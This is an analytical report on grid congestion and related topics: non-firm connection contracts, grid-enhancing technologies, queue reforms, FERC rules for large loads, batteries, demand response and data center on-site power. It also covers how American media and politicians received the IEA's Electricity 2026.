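The Dutch version guarantees a customer's full capacity 85% of the time and lets the operator limit the customer during the other 15%, or 1,314 hours a year. In the worst case, the operator would cut the customer off completely for all of those hours. A 100 MW data center running at 80% of capacity would then lose about 105,000 megawatt-hours a year and need another source of power for the equivalent of 55 days. A battery owner could avoid much of the loss by charging at other times.

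In return, customers connect sooner and pay no charge for contracted capacity, which can cut their grid tariff by up to half. By April 2025, projects totaling more than 70 GW had applied for this type of contract. TenneT, the Dutch transmission company, expects its new rules to free up 9 GW, so most applicants would still have to wait.

When several users have non-firm contracts, the operator also needs a rule for whom to cut first. Suppose three 50 MW wind farms share a line that can carry 120 MW. If all three run at full power, the operator has to cut 30 MW.

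| Rule | Who loses output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Last in, first out | The newest farm loses 30 MW | National Grid, UK |
| In proportion to size | Each farm loses 10 MW | National Grid, New York |
| Equal cuts over time | The farm that has used least of its quota of cuts | Electricity North West, UK |
| By price | The farm asking the most for its power | Similar to the Texas and Australian markets |

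"Last in, first out" protects older farms because new connections don't increase their losses. But the newest farm bears all the risk and may struggle to get a loan. Sharing the cuts is easier on newcomers, though each new connection then reduces the income of existing farms, whose owners can't know in advance how many more will connect.

The cost of a cut also depends on when it happens. Take a wind farm that sells 100 gigawatt-hours a year at an average of €60 per megawatt-hour, earning €6 million. Losing 5 gigawatt-hours of sales costs it €100,000 when the price is €20, but €1 million, a sixth of its income, when the price is €200. Wind and solar farms usually face congestion when output is plentiful and prices are low. Batteries are more exposed to expensive cuts because they can earn much of their money during a few price spikes.

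These contracts are spreading anyway. An EU directive requires regulators to develop rules for them where grid capacity is short, and 15 member countries had them in place by November 2025. In Denmark, operators can disconnect large customers with such contracts whenever the grid is constrained. Japan applies non-firm terms to all new generators, even where the grid has room. The IEA notes that mandatory rules have met opposition in other markets.

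### Getting more power through existing lines

Heat limits how much power many overhead lines can carry, because current warms the wires, making them expand and sag toward the ground. Operators traditionally set a fixed limit that is safe in hot weather with little wind. With **dynamic line rating**, they use sensors and weather forecasts to estimate how much the air is cooling a line, and raise the limit when conditions allow.

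Lines with this system can typically carry 20% to 30% more power for around 90% of the year. The gain is smallest on hot, still afternoons, which is often when air conditioners need the most power. The system is more useful for wind farms because the wind that drives the turbines also cools the lines nearby.

**Power-flow control** helps when one line is full and another still has room. Electricity divides between parallel lines according to how strongly each one opposes alternating current, regardless of how much it can safely carry. Suppose two lines can each carry 1,000 MW, but the first offers half as much opposition as the second. The first will carry two-thirds of the power, so it will be full when the total reaches 1,500 MW, with only 500 MW on the second. A device that increases the opposition on the first line can balance the two and raise the total to 2,000 MW.

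Real networks have many more paths, and the IEA puts the usual gain at 10% to 20%. In northern England these devices freed up more than 2 GW. Topology optimization software can also move power away from full lines by finding better ways to set the circuit breakers in substations.

**Reconductoring** means replacing a line's wires but keeping its towers. Advanced wires sag less when hot and can carry up to twice as much power. Keeping the towers also avoids the full permitting process. TenneT is raising the limit on part of its Dutch high-voltage grid by 60%, from 2,500 to 4,000 amperes. Around 20% of American lines are candidates, particularly those shorter than 50 miles. Longer lines often reach voltage or stability limits before they get too hot, so better wires help them less.

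**Voltage uprating** means running a line at a higher voltage. Because power is voltage multiplied by current, doubling the voltage delivers twice the power with the same current and the same heating. Ireland is converting local lines from 10,000 to 20,000 volts, which the IEA says will quadruple their capacity. Capacity can quadruple where it is limited by the voltage drop along the line, because this limit rises with the square of the voltage. Uprating is expensive because it usually requires new transformers and insulators, and often new towers.

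The IEA's table lists these gains and lead times. The last column shows the agency's estimate of how much capacity each technology could free up worldwide if used alone.

| | Capacity gain | Share of the grid where it could be used | How reliably available | Lead time | World potential on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating | 20–30% | 5–15% | Low | 1–2 years | 165–230 GW |
| Dynamic transformer rating | 5–15% | 5–15% | Low | 1–2 years | 75–115 GW |
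| Topology optimization | 5–15% | 10–20% | Medium | 1–2 years | 75–120 GW |
| Power-flow control | 10–20% | 10–20% | Medium | 2–3 years | 165–260 GW |
| Batteries that back up lines | 30–40% | 1–5% | Medium | 2–3 years | 95–140 GW |
| Reconductoring | 50–100% | 1–5% | High | 3–4 years | 255–320 GW |
| Voltage uprating | 100–200% | 1–5% | High | 4–7 years | 360–460 GW |

(The gain for voltage uprating looks high. Britain is raising some lines from 275,000 to 400,000 volts and Norway has raised others from 300,000 to 420,000. With the same current, that adds 45% and 40%. The table presumably assumes larger steps, or new wires at the same time.)

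The last column adds up to between 1,190 and 1,645 GW, more than twice the IEA's combined estimate of 450 to 700 GW. By coincidence, this sum is also close to the headline total of 1,200 to 1,600 GW, which includes non-firm contracts.

The gains can't be added because several technologies often relieve the same bottleneck. Suppose power has to pass through a line that can carry 1,000 MW and then a transformer that can carry 1,100 MW. Dynamic line rating might raise the line's limit to 1,250 MW, but only 100 MW more would get through because the transformer would then be at its limit. New wires could raise the line's limit to 2,000 MW, but they would also add only 100 MW, whether installed alone or with dynamic line rating.

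The IEA describes the capacity from these upgrades as "near-term", which fits the first three technologies in the table because they take one or two years. Voltage uprating has the largest potential, but a project that started in 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2033. The upgrades that arrive soonest are also generally the least reliable, because much of their capacity depends on the weather.

The IEA thinks the obstacles to dynamic line rating are mostly institutional. Operators are cautious because a blackout would be far worse for them than a few hours of unused capacity. Many regulators also let grid companies earn a return on their investments, so a new line can be more profitable than sensors that postpone the need for it.

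### Who gets a connection first

Many grid operators used to handle connection requests in the order they arrived, which rewarded developers for applying early, even with projects that might never be built. Under "first ready, first served" rules, a project has to show progress to keep its place. American developers must now pay a deposit and have legal rights to at least 90% of the project's land when they apply. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, removes projects that miss key milestones, and the developers lose their deposits. The British government expects its reforms to release around 100 GW from the queues.

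Operators are also speeding up the studies. MISO expects automation to make part of its process eight times faster. Howland (2026) reported in November, in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*, that federal regulators had approved a faster process for older groups of requests totaling about 125 GW. MISO said these requests would otherwise have faced delays.

Some countries choose projects by criteria other than readiness, because a project that is ready may not be the best use of scarce capacity. The Dutch regulator plans to prioritize projects that reduce congestion, then security services and hospitals, then basic needs such as housing and schools. Spain is allocating 3.7 GW to large customers, favoring those that would cut carbon emissions most. Romania auctions ten-year connections for power plants and storage. Giving capacity to the highest bidder works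 reasonably well among competing solar farms, but it would work less well between a data center and a housing project, because the data center could almost always pay more.

Ireland has some of the strictest rules for data centers. Since December 2025, new ones have had to provide generators or storage that can match their maximum draw from the grid, and get at least 80% of their yearly electricity from renewable sources in Ireland. A 100 MW data center running at 80% of capacity would need 100 MW of its own backup and the output of about 210 MW of wind farms, if these averaged 30% of their capacity. The rules protect the grid when supply is tightest, but they make each data center more expensive and could send some developers to other countries.

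Britain is trying to attract data centers with its AI Growth Zones. Data centers of 100 to 500 MW that the government considers strategically important get priority for grid connections there and can reserve them. Developers can also build their own high-voltage lines and substations. The government also wants to remove speculative connection requests, but other customers may still wait longer because AI gets priority.

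### The American proceeding on large loads

On 23 October 2025 the US energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider national rules for connecting large customers. FERC generally defines large customers as those that draw more than 20 MW.

In December, FERC separately ordered the grid operator PJM to write clear rules for data centers that share a site and a grid connection with a power plant. FERC had found PJM's existing rules "unjust and unreasonable", as Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers* explains.

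In the larger case, FERC ordered six grid operators on 18 June 2026 either to justify their existing rules or to propose changes, instead of issuing a single national rule. *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026), by the law firm Willkie, compares this with an earlier national rule for power plants, which led to rounds of compliance filings and lawsuits. Separate orders limit that risk and let each region keep its own system, but developers will have to deal with six sets of rules.

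The orders cover five subjects, including transparency about transmission costs and preventing large customers from shifting costs onto others. They apply only to the six operators' regions, though FERC may act elsewhere later, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* (2026). The six don't include ERCOT, the Texas operator with an enormous queue, because most of its grid is outside FERC's authority.

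FERC extended the original deadline of 17 August to mid-November (Howland, 2026). In the meantime, it rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large customers that hadn't arranged matching new generation. FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Grid operators in the United States therefore can't simply impose non-firm terms on data centers, even where that might be the fastest way to connect them.

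PJM now proposes to study requests from large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review. That should help, because a new power plant near a data center can reduce the need for new lines, and separate studies may miss this. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generation, and clearer costs. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) counted five filings on 19 November, but an investor newsletter article, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026), reports that all six operators had filed by that day.

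FERC now has to decide whether to accept the proposals. In June, Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to address its concerns (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). More than a year after the energy secretary's directive, most of the new rules are still proposals.

### Is the grid the main limit?

The IEA calls a lack of grid capacity a critical bottleneck "in many regions" but doesn't rank it against other shortages. The news site Electrek went further, concluding from *Electricity 2026* that the grid has replaced generation as the main bottleneck.

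Construction times support Electrek's view, since a new line usually takes longer to build than a solar farm or data center, and longer than a large transformer takes to deliver. A shortage of lines also holds back both new supply and new demand, whereas a shortage of memory chips affects only data centers. Technology companies account for nearly all of the $28 billion in gas turbine orders for on-site power, and many of them would presumably have preferred a grid connection if one had been available in time.

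Gas turbines are also scarce. Orders for new gas plants reached 130 GW in 2025, the most in 25 years, and demand from the United States and the Middle East leaves few turbines for other countries that want them soon. A company planning a gas plant in Southeast Asia may get permission to connect to the grid well before it gets a turbine. Memory chips for AI data centers are scarce too, and a faster grid connection doesn't help a company that has no servers.

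Solar power has also grown by record amounts despite the connection queues. Some American developers withdrew their projects because of tax changes, and better power lines wouldn't have prevented those withdrawals.

Slow permitting is the main reason new lines take so long, so permits don't really belong on a list of alternatives to the grid. If a government spends more on grids without speeding up permits, it may mostly push up the price of transformers.

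The grid is probably the most widespread limit, and in places like the Netherlands and Dublin it is clearly the main one. For gas plants the limit is more likely to be turbines, and for many AI data centers it may currently be chips. To rank these limits worldwide, researchers would need to know how many projects have their permits, money and equipment and are waiting only for a connection. The closest available figure is the almost 600 GW of late-stage renewables, but it includes projects that developers may still abandon.

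## Batteries, flexible demand and on-site power

The IEA forecasts that solar and wind will grow from 17% of the world's electricity in 2025 to 27% in 2030. Because total generation also grows, their output nearly doubles, from about 5,400 to 10,200 TWh a year. Batteries are spreading quickly to help manage this growth. They are good at moving solar power from noon to the evening but store far too little for a dark, windless week in winter. Customers who can use less when power is scarce could help much more than they do now.

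Data centers might be among those customers. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), estimates that existing American power systems could supply 76 GW of new demand if that demand fell somewhat during about 85 hours a year. Many developers plan to build their own gas plants instead, though very few of those plants are running.

### Minutes, hours and seasons

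Clouds can cut a solar farm's output within minutes, and the wind can drop below the forecast just as quickly, so operators need equipment that reacts almost at once. Great Britain buys a service that requires providers to reach full power about one second after a fault, and batteries now supply most of it.

Over a few hours, the main problem is sunset, when solar output fades just as people come home and switch on lights, cookers and air conditioners. Other plants then have to ramp up quickly. Around noon on sunny weekends and holidays, the problem is too much power. On 10 August 2025, Father's Day in Brazil, small solar systems alone met almost 40% of midday demand. The grid operator turned down hydropower and thermal plants and reportedly curtailed about 98% of the scheduled output of large wind and solar farms.

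Operators can't switch off everything else at such times. Some large spinning generators have to keep running because they hold the grid's frequency and voltage steady, and operators can't control many rooftop panels remotely. In Germany, they couldn't remotely control about 40 of the 100 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2024.

Australia's main grid has come closest to having too little load to stay stable. Its load fell to a record low of 9.7 GW in October 2025, while rooftop and other small solar systems supplied 58% of total demand. The market operator estimates that the grid needs a load of at least 4.3 GW, or 7 GW during some planned outages. In 2024, the operator expected the yearly minimum to fall by 1.2 GW a year, a rate that would take it from 9.7 GW to 7 GW in little more than two years. In 2025 the minimum fell by only about 0.4 GW, and at that rate it would reach 7 GW in about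 seven years.

Seasonal gaps last longest, so countries keep plants that can run for days in winter. The IEA still considers conventional power plants the main source of flexibility.

### A day with too much solar power

The table shows an invented sunny day on a small grid with no batteries.

| | Hours | Demand | Available solar | Price per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night (10 p.m.–7 a.m.) | 9 | 600 MW | 0 | $50 |
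| Morning and afternoon | 7 | 700 MW | 400 MW | $45 |
| Midday (10 a.m.–2 p.m.) | 4 | 700 MW | 900 MW | −$5 |
| Evening (6–10 p.m.) | 4 | 1,000 MW | 0 | $120 |

At midday, 200 MW of solar power has no buyer and the price falls below zero, so producers pay to deliver electricity. Some accept this because a subsidy covers the loss or because stopping and restarting a plant would cost more.

The average price over the 24 hours is $51. Solar farms sell half their electricity at −$5 and half at $45, so they earn an average of $20. Their "capture rate", the price they earn divided by the average market price, is 39%.

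Actual capture rates for large solar farms in France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands fell from more than 100% in 2018 to below 60% in 2025. In the Australian states of Victoria and Queensland they are below 30%, and over 40% of solar output there is produced when prices are negative, compared with 25% in Germany. Wind farms have generally kept capture rates above 80%, since they also produce at night and in winter. Low capture rates make new solar farms harder to finance and could slow the solar growth the IEA forecasts unless storage or flexible demand grows too.

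A 200 MW battery that can run at full power for four hours would absorb the whole midday surplus of 800 megawatt-hours. If it lost 15% of that energy, it could deliver 170 MW throughout the evening, and other plants would supply 830 MW instead of 1,000. At the prices in the table, its owner would receive $4,000 for charging and $81,600 for the evening sales.

A second battery would earn less, because there would be no surplus left to absorb. As more batteries charge at noon and discharge in the evening, they raise the midday price and lower the evening one. This benefits solar farms but gradually shrinks the price difference that battery owners profit from.

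### 108 GW in a year

The world added 108 GW of batteries in 2025, 40% more than the year before, and China installed about 60% of them, according to the IEA. ESS News' *Global battery additions reached 108 GW in 2025, according to IEA* (2026) reports that 87 GW of the total was utility-scale, and only about 24 GW of that shared a site with renewables. Falling costs explain much of the growth. The average utility-scale project cost about $150 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2024, about 40% less than a year earlier.

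In 2024, utility-scale battery capacity reached almost 25% of peak load in California and around 15% in South Australia and the United Kingdom, up from less than 5% in all three in 2019. California's batteries have at times supplied about a quarter of the evening peak, replacing gas plants. They can run for 3.4 hours on average, partly because state rules give full credit only for output that a battery can sustain for four hours.

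Batteries in Texas can discharge at full power for an average of 1.4 hours, and those in Germany for 1.5. Many early projects made money by correcting small frequency deviations, which takes little stored energy, but that market saturates quickly. In Texas, the cost of such services per megawatt-hour fell by 74% in 2024. Newer batteries in Texas and elsewhere are used more to shift electricity from midday to evening. Germany has far more battery capacity in homes than in utility-scale projects, although the companies LEAG and Fluence are building a 1,000 MW battery there with four hours of storage.

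The IEA also notes that more battery capacity was added in 2025 than gas capacity in any single year. This comparison makes batteries look more capable than they are because it leaves out how long they can run. Most new batteries run for about two hours, so the 108 GW added in 2025 can deliver roughly 220 gigawatt-hours before recharging, while gas plants can keep running for days. The world had about 210 GW of utility-scale batteries at the end of 2025. If they could run for an average of two and a half hours at full power, together they could meet world demand for about ten minutes.

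Batteries may also be partly empty when a peak begins, and extreme heat can reduce their output. Grid operators therefore usually count only part of a battery's capacity toward reliability. In California, batteries make up just under a fifth of the capacity counted this way, and gas plants are still the largest source. Italy and Great Britain now support batteries and other storage that can run for eight hours or more, which would cover a winter night but not a week.

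### Paying customers to use less

Demand response means customers change their electricity use in return for a payment or a lower price. A factory might sign a contract to cut its load when the grid operator asks, or a household might charge its car at noon because power is cheaper then.

The IEA estimates that power systems used only about 100 GW of demand response in 2024. Industry provided around 75 GW, buildings around 30 GW and transport less than 5 GW. Home air conditioners add about 600 GW to peak loads worldwide. If their owners agreed to cut that by a tenth, the 60 GW saved would be twice what all buildings provided in 2024.

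In Québec, 340,000 customers took part in demand-reduction events in the winter of 2024–25, up from 20,000 five years earlier. They reduced demand by around 330 MW per event, or about 1 kW each. Britain's program had 2.6 million participating homes and businesses in the winter of 2023–24, but saved only 3.7 gigawatt-hours in total, or 1.4 kWh per participant. The following winter, the operator bought 5.4 gigawatt-hours of reductions and received 3.9, a shortfall of more than a quarter.

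The IEA finds several barriers:

- Many customers pay the same price at all hours, so they gain nothing by shifting their use. Others have no smart meter to record when they used power.
- Someone has to estimate how much a customer would have used without the request. If the estimate is too high, the program pays for savings that never happened.
- Companies called aggregators combine many small customers, but some markets have minimum bid sizes that exclude them or require consent from the customers' electricity suppliers. France lets aggregators sell reductions without that consent.
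- Households have to trust a company to control their heating or cooling, and factories may need expensive new controls.

Flexible demand could save the United States $15 billion a year by 2030, according to an estimate the IEA cites, but the figure is uncertain. It comes from a 2019 study that, according to Norris and colleagues, assumed up to 200 GW of US demand response, twice what the whole world uses now. Australia's government has taken a simpler approach, scheduling a policy for July 2026 that requires retailers in some regions to offer households at least three free hours of electricity around midday.

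### Can a data center turn down?

Norris and colleagues used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid operators and utilities that cover 95% of US peak load. For each one, they treated its highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most it could serve in each season. They then added a constant new load to every hour and calculated how much of that load the operator would have to cut to stay within those limits. They looked for the largest new load for which the cuts, averaged over the nine years, stayed within a chosen share of the load's yearly energy use.

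| Energy cut | New load | Hours a year with a cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The grid has so much room because average demand is only about 53% of the peak. The cuts are also mild. An annual loss of 0.25% equals 22 hours at full power, or about a quarter of the load when spread over 85 hours. By comparison, the Dutch non-firm contract allows limits in 1,314 hours a year.

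The 76 GW is about three times the increase in average US data center demand that the IEA expects by 2030. However, Norris and colleagues didn't test whether transmission lines could carry the power, or how quickly plants could start and ramp. They call the result a first-order estimate and warn against reading it as the load that could actually connect. PJM, which serves the Virginia data center cluster, accounts for only 13 of the 76 GW. But Norris and colleagues also ignored the reserve capacity that utilities keep above the record peak, which lowers their estimate.

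The method also averages over nine years, so it doesn't show the worst year, when a data center might face much longer cuts. The plants that sit idle outside peak hours mostly burn gas or coal, so supplying a large new load from them would raise emissions unless developers also added clean power.

Data center operators have mostly stayed out of demand response. They face contractual penalties if they fail to deliver the level of service they promised customers, and in a shared building they would have to agree with many tenants on who cuts back. Payments for cutting back have also been small compared with the value of the computing. AI data centers earn $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, or about $1,100 to $1,400 per megawatt-hour. Electricity normally costs far less than that, so few operators would idle their chips just to save power.

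Flexibility is worth far more to a data center if it brings a faster grid connection. At the same revenue, cuts of 0.25% would cost $25,000 to $30,000 per megawatt a year, while opening a year earlier would bring in $10 million to $12 million per megawatt. A data center therefore has good reason to accept cuts in exchange for connecting a year sooner, even if the revenue lost to idle chips is a good reason to refuse ordinary demand response.

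Whether a site can cut its computing depends on the kind of work it runs. Operators can pause the training of an AI model and resume it from a saved copy, but they can't make users wait until the evening for an answer. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate from EPRI, a power industry research institute, that answering users takes 60% of a model's yearly energy. The flexible share of computing will shrink if that use keeps growing, although companies can move some of the work to other regions.

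Field experience with flexible demand at data centers is limited. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2012 that data centers could typically shed 10% of their load within 6 to 15 minutes. Google has postponed non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in several American regions, Europe and Taiwan. A bitcoin miner in Texas has cut its load by up to 95%, but unlike many data centers, it has no customers waiting for results. EPRI began multi-year demonstrations with technology companies and utilities in October 2024.

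The IEA recommends offering data centers faster grid connections in return for demand response. (One reviewer of the report, Varun Sivaram, works for Emerald AI, whose software reduces data centers' load on request.) Texas has gone further with a 2025 law that lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, disconnect customers above 75 MW when the grid is under stress.

A data center could also keep computing when it cuts its grid use by drawing on a battery. At $150 per kilowatt-hour, a battery that could run an entire 100 MW site for four hours would cost $60 million, or 5% to 6% of the site's yearly revenue. It would hold several times the energy needed for a typical cut in the Duke study, but not enough for every long one. The IEA counts 45 GW of new backup batteries in 2025, mostly for data centers, but these usually last only until a generator starts.

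### Building a power plant instead

On-site power lets a developer avoid the grid connection queue or start computing while waiting in it. Counts of American plans vary widely. The IEA counted 47 GW of on-site gas projects for data centers in June 2026. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, found about 90 GW at 59 sites, using permits, company filings and satellite images collected by his data company, Cleanview. The Dutch bank Rabobank puts the total at more than 130 GW, including sources other than gas.

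Only about 2 GW was running in mid-2026, and another 1 GW was under construction. Three-quarters of the running capacity belonged to Elon Musk's xAI, which has nearly 60 turbines at two sites near Memphis, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Thomas expects between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027, depending mostly on delays. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas may power data centers worldwide by 2030.

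The most efficient large gas turbines take three to seven years to arrive, so developers are also buying truck-mounted generators, engines of a few megawatts each and turbines based on aircraft engines. The developer Crusoe ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold power equipment. Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, can arrive in 90 days, according to Rabobank. But the leading maker, Bloom Energy, produces only about 1 GW a year, and the developers of a single project in New Mexico plan to use up to 2.45 GW.

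Without a grid connection, developers also have to build 30% to 70% more capacity than a data center's demand to supply it reliably, the IEA calculates. Sudden swings in demand make this harder. New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings* reports that load in one block of AI servers jumped from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, faster than gas turbines or diesel generators can respond. Developers therefore add batteries. Meta's planned 350 MW gas plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, includes 339 MW of them.

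Rabobank puts the cost of on-site power at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. Even at the largest difference, $75, on-site power would cost a data center running at 80% of capacity only about $0.5 million more per megawatt a year, or around 5% of its revenue. The consultancy Modo Energy calculates that at $125 per megawatt-hour, a data center's entire power bill would be about 13% of its computing revenue.

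Permits and equipment are bigger obstacles to on-site power than cost. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for the fuel cell project, and a data center in New Jersey has struggled to get an air permit for its gas engines. The IEA says on-site power may not be faster at scale, because turbines are scarce too.

The pollution is partly local. In Virginia, people living a few hundred feet from one data center compare its eight turbines to jet engines. Fuel cells emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines, but they still emit carbon dioxide when they run on natural gas. Methane leaks from gas production add to the warming (IBTimes UK, *A Close Look Behind the Boom in Gas-Fired Power Projects*).

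If the IEA's 15 to 27 GW ran at 60% of capacity and emitted at the same rate as typical gas plants, it would add 33 to 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.2% to 0.4% of power sector emissions. Small turbines and engines are less efficient, so the real figure would probably be higher. The net increase would be smaller, because power plants on the grid would have burned some gas to supply the same data centers.

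Many developers plan to connect to the grid later and keep their generators as backup. A data center with its own plant could then accept a flexible connection without idling any chips. In the mildest Duke case, it would need the plant for around 85 hours a year, about 1% of the time, instead of burning gas all year.

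## How the report was received in American politics and media

Two American outlets on opposite sides of the energy debate repeated most of the figures in *Electricity 2026* correctly but drew very different conclusions from them. Within two weeks of the report's release, the IEA was also in a political fight over its long-term climate scenarios, not this report. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave the agency about a year to drop its net-zero agenda or lose the United States as a member. The United States was still a member in November 2026, when the IEA published another net-zero scenario.

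### Two readings of the same figures

Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles and clean energy, presented the report as good news about renewables and bad news about grids. The Institute for Energy Research, a Washington think tank that opposes subsidies and mandates for renewables, used many of the same figures to argue for more dependable power plants.

The institute took several facts from Electrek and credits the site by name, but it made small changes. Electrek wrote that "battery storage" was waiting in the connection queues. The institute changed this to "expensive battery storage" and still attributed it to Electrek.

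| | *Electricity 2026* | Electrek | Institute for Energy Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers of demand, in order | Industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning, data centers | Electric vehicles, data centers and AI, industry, air conditioning | Industry, AI data centers, air conditioning, electric vehicles |
| Waiting projects that could connect | 1,200–1,600 GW | Up to 1,600 GW | Up to 1,600 GW |
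| Renewables and coal | Almost level in 2025, renewables ahead in 2026 | The same | Not mentioned |
| Main obstacle | Grids, "in many regions" | Grids, no longer generation | Grid connections, and the cost of wind, solar and batteries |

(The institute's list of drivers is from its key takeaways. Further down, it uses the IEA's order.)

Both outlets give only the top of the IEA's rough range for how many projects could connect. Neither mentions that developers will never build many of the queued projects, so readers would probably think 2,500 GW of real projects are stuck.

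Electrek's coverage is accurate on renewables and coal. It overstates the report by saying it "makes clear" that generation is no longer the main bottleneck, since the IEA never ranks generation and grids as bottlenecks. The forecast of flat emissions does depend on clean power getting connected on time, as Electrek writes, but it also depends on demand.

The Institute for Energy Research objects that grid connection queues often consist of wind and solar projects that "contribute very little to peak demand". Renewables make up most of the IEA's total, but solar farms help a good deal when demand peaks on a hot afternoon. The queues also contain many batteries, which already help to meet California's evening peak. The IEA's total can't show that developers are neglecting gas or nuclear power, because it leaves those plants out.

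The institute cites an EIA estimate of $126 per megawatt-hour for batteries, which it describes as double the cost of new gas plants and four times that of new solar. Those ratios put gas at about $63 and solar at about $32, so new solar power costs half as much as new gas power. If a quarter of the solar output went through batteries, the average cost would be about the same as for gas, ignoring charging losses. The institute's argument about reliability is stronger than its argument about cost, because batteries would still run out during a dark, windless week in winter.

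The institute also points out that China added 80 to 100 GW of coal plants in 2025, despite its reputation for green energy. But coal generation there fell slightly that year, so the plants ran less on average. The institute leaves out the IEA's supply forecast, including the growth in gas power, which would have helped its case.

One of the institute's key takeaways is that high electricity costs are forcing industries to move abroad, "mainly due to government policies". The institute doesn't attribute this explanation to the IEA, but includes it in a list that begins with the IEA's forecasts, where readers could easily mistake it for an IEA finding.

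### Moving AI up the list

The IEA lists data centers last among its four main drivers of demand. Electrek puts "data centers, and AI" right after electric vehicles, and the Institute for Energy Research puts "AI data centers" second in its takeaways. Data centers of all kinds account for about 9% of the global increase in demand, but neither Electrek nor the institute gives their share, so a reader could reasonably conclude that AI is one of the two largest causes.

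The institute writes that AI data centers and electrification "pushed by their political leaders" drive demand growth in all rich countries. This would be less misleading to an American reader, since data centers account for about half of the growth forecast for the United States. In the EU, they contribute at most a quarter. Air conditioners, which people buy in hot summers without encouragement from politicians, also add to demand there.

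### Wright's case against net zero

Energy ministers from the IEA's member countries met in Paris on 18 and 19 February 2026, 12 days after the report came out. The day before the meeting, Wright, a former fracking executive whose department has been ordering old coal plants to stay open, accused the agency of behaving like a "climate advocacy organization", Le Gentil and Camut (2026) reported in *US threatens to quit International Energy Agency*.

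Two days later, Wright set a looser deadline than the headlines suggested. *US Energy Secretary Wright pressures IEA to quit net zero agenda* (Hernandez and Crellin, 2026) reports that he promised to use all available pressure to get the IEA to change "in the next year or so". He also said the goal was not to withdraw, because China could gain influence over the agency if the United States left.

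Net zero means that countries emit no more greenhouse gas than they remove from the atmosphere. Wright calls the goal of reaching it by 2050 a "destructive illusion". He put the chance of success at 0.0% and accused the IEA of basing scenarios on "climate ambitions" instead of energy data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chris Wright gives IEA one year to ditch ‘net-zero’ climate agenda* (2026). He thinks countries that give up fossil fuels to reach net zero are committing "economic suicide", and that an agency founded to protect energy security shouldn't help them.

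He also complained about the IEA's projection that oil demand would peak this decade, which he called "nonsensical" in June 2025, according to E&E News' *Trump team pushes for ouster of top IEA official*. That projection came from a different scenario, Stated Policies.

Other Republicans had been making the same case for more than a year. In December 2024 Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming released a report on the IEA's "flawed modeling", which accused the agency of becoming a cheerleader for the energy transition. *Barrasso Issues Report on the International Energy Agency* (2024), from the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, has excerpts. One quotes French President Emmanuel Macron, a supporter of the IEA's climate work, calling the agency the "armed wing" for implementing the Paris climate agreement.

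### The agency's answer

Fatih Birol, the IEA's head, replied that the agency's credibility comes from measuring trends, not from supporting political positions. *Europe defies Trump team over IEA climate fight* (Schonhardt, 2026) quotes him as saying that being neutral "doesn't mean we don't take sides", and that the agency is on the side of secure, affordable and sustainable energy.

The agency also argues that its scenarios aren't forecasts, as it did in the argument over solar power. Sophie Hermans, the Dutch deputy prime minister who chaired the meeting, told AFP that governments need all the scenarios, including net zero, to understand the consequences of what they do or don't do (AFP's *US threatens to leave IEA if net zero focus remains* (2026)).

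*Electricity 2026* gives some support to Wright's view that the world is unlikely to reach net zero, because it forecasts that power plants will emit almost as much in 2030 as in 2025. But even if he is right, that is not a reason to delete the net-zero scenario. The IEA built it to calculate what reaching the target would take, and a government that opposes the target could use the same numbers to argue that it costs too much.

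His complaint is more convincing about how people use the scenarios. Schonhardt notes that the IEA's analyses can move markets and guide investment. An investor who mistakes a net-zero scenario for a prediction might put too little money into oil and gas. Clearer labels would help, and the agency could add them without dropping anything.

By then the IEA had made one change that Wright wanted. In November 2025 it brought back the Current Policies Scenario, in which oil and gas demand keeps growing for decades. Wright praised Birol for this in Paris. Quiñones (2025) reported in *Republicans cheer International Energy Agency’s forecasting shift* that Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee had welcomed the scenario's return before it was published.

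People disagree about why the scenario returned. The IEA said it dropped the scenario in 2020 because the pandemic was disrupting energy markets and policies, and that it made sense to revisit it once the crisis had passed. Mathiesen and Munster (2026), in *US two years behind on payments to energy club*, describe its return as an attempt to accommodate Republican pressure. The timing fits their account, since Barrasso and others had been complaining since 2024, but doesn't prove it. A scenario limited to existing policies is a useful comparison whatever the reason for including it.

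### A meeting without a joint statement

European ministers didn't give way. Austria's energy secretary, Elisabeth Zehetner, said Europe wouldn't be "blackmailed", and Macron told the meeting in a video address that long-term investors choose nuclear power, renewables, storage and smart grids. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, was more conciliatory. According to a Reuters story in IENE's *US To West's Energy Watchdog* (2026), he thought the two sides had enough in common to keep working together, for example on nuclear energy. Euronews (2026) reported that EU leaders called the agency a "trusted pillar" of the energy world.

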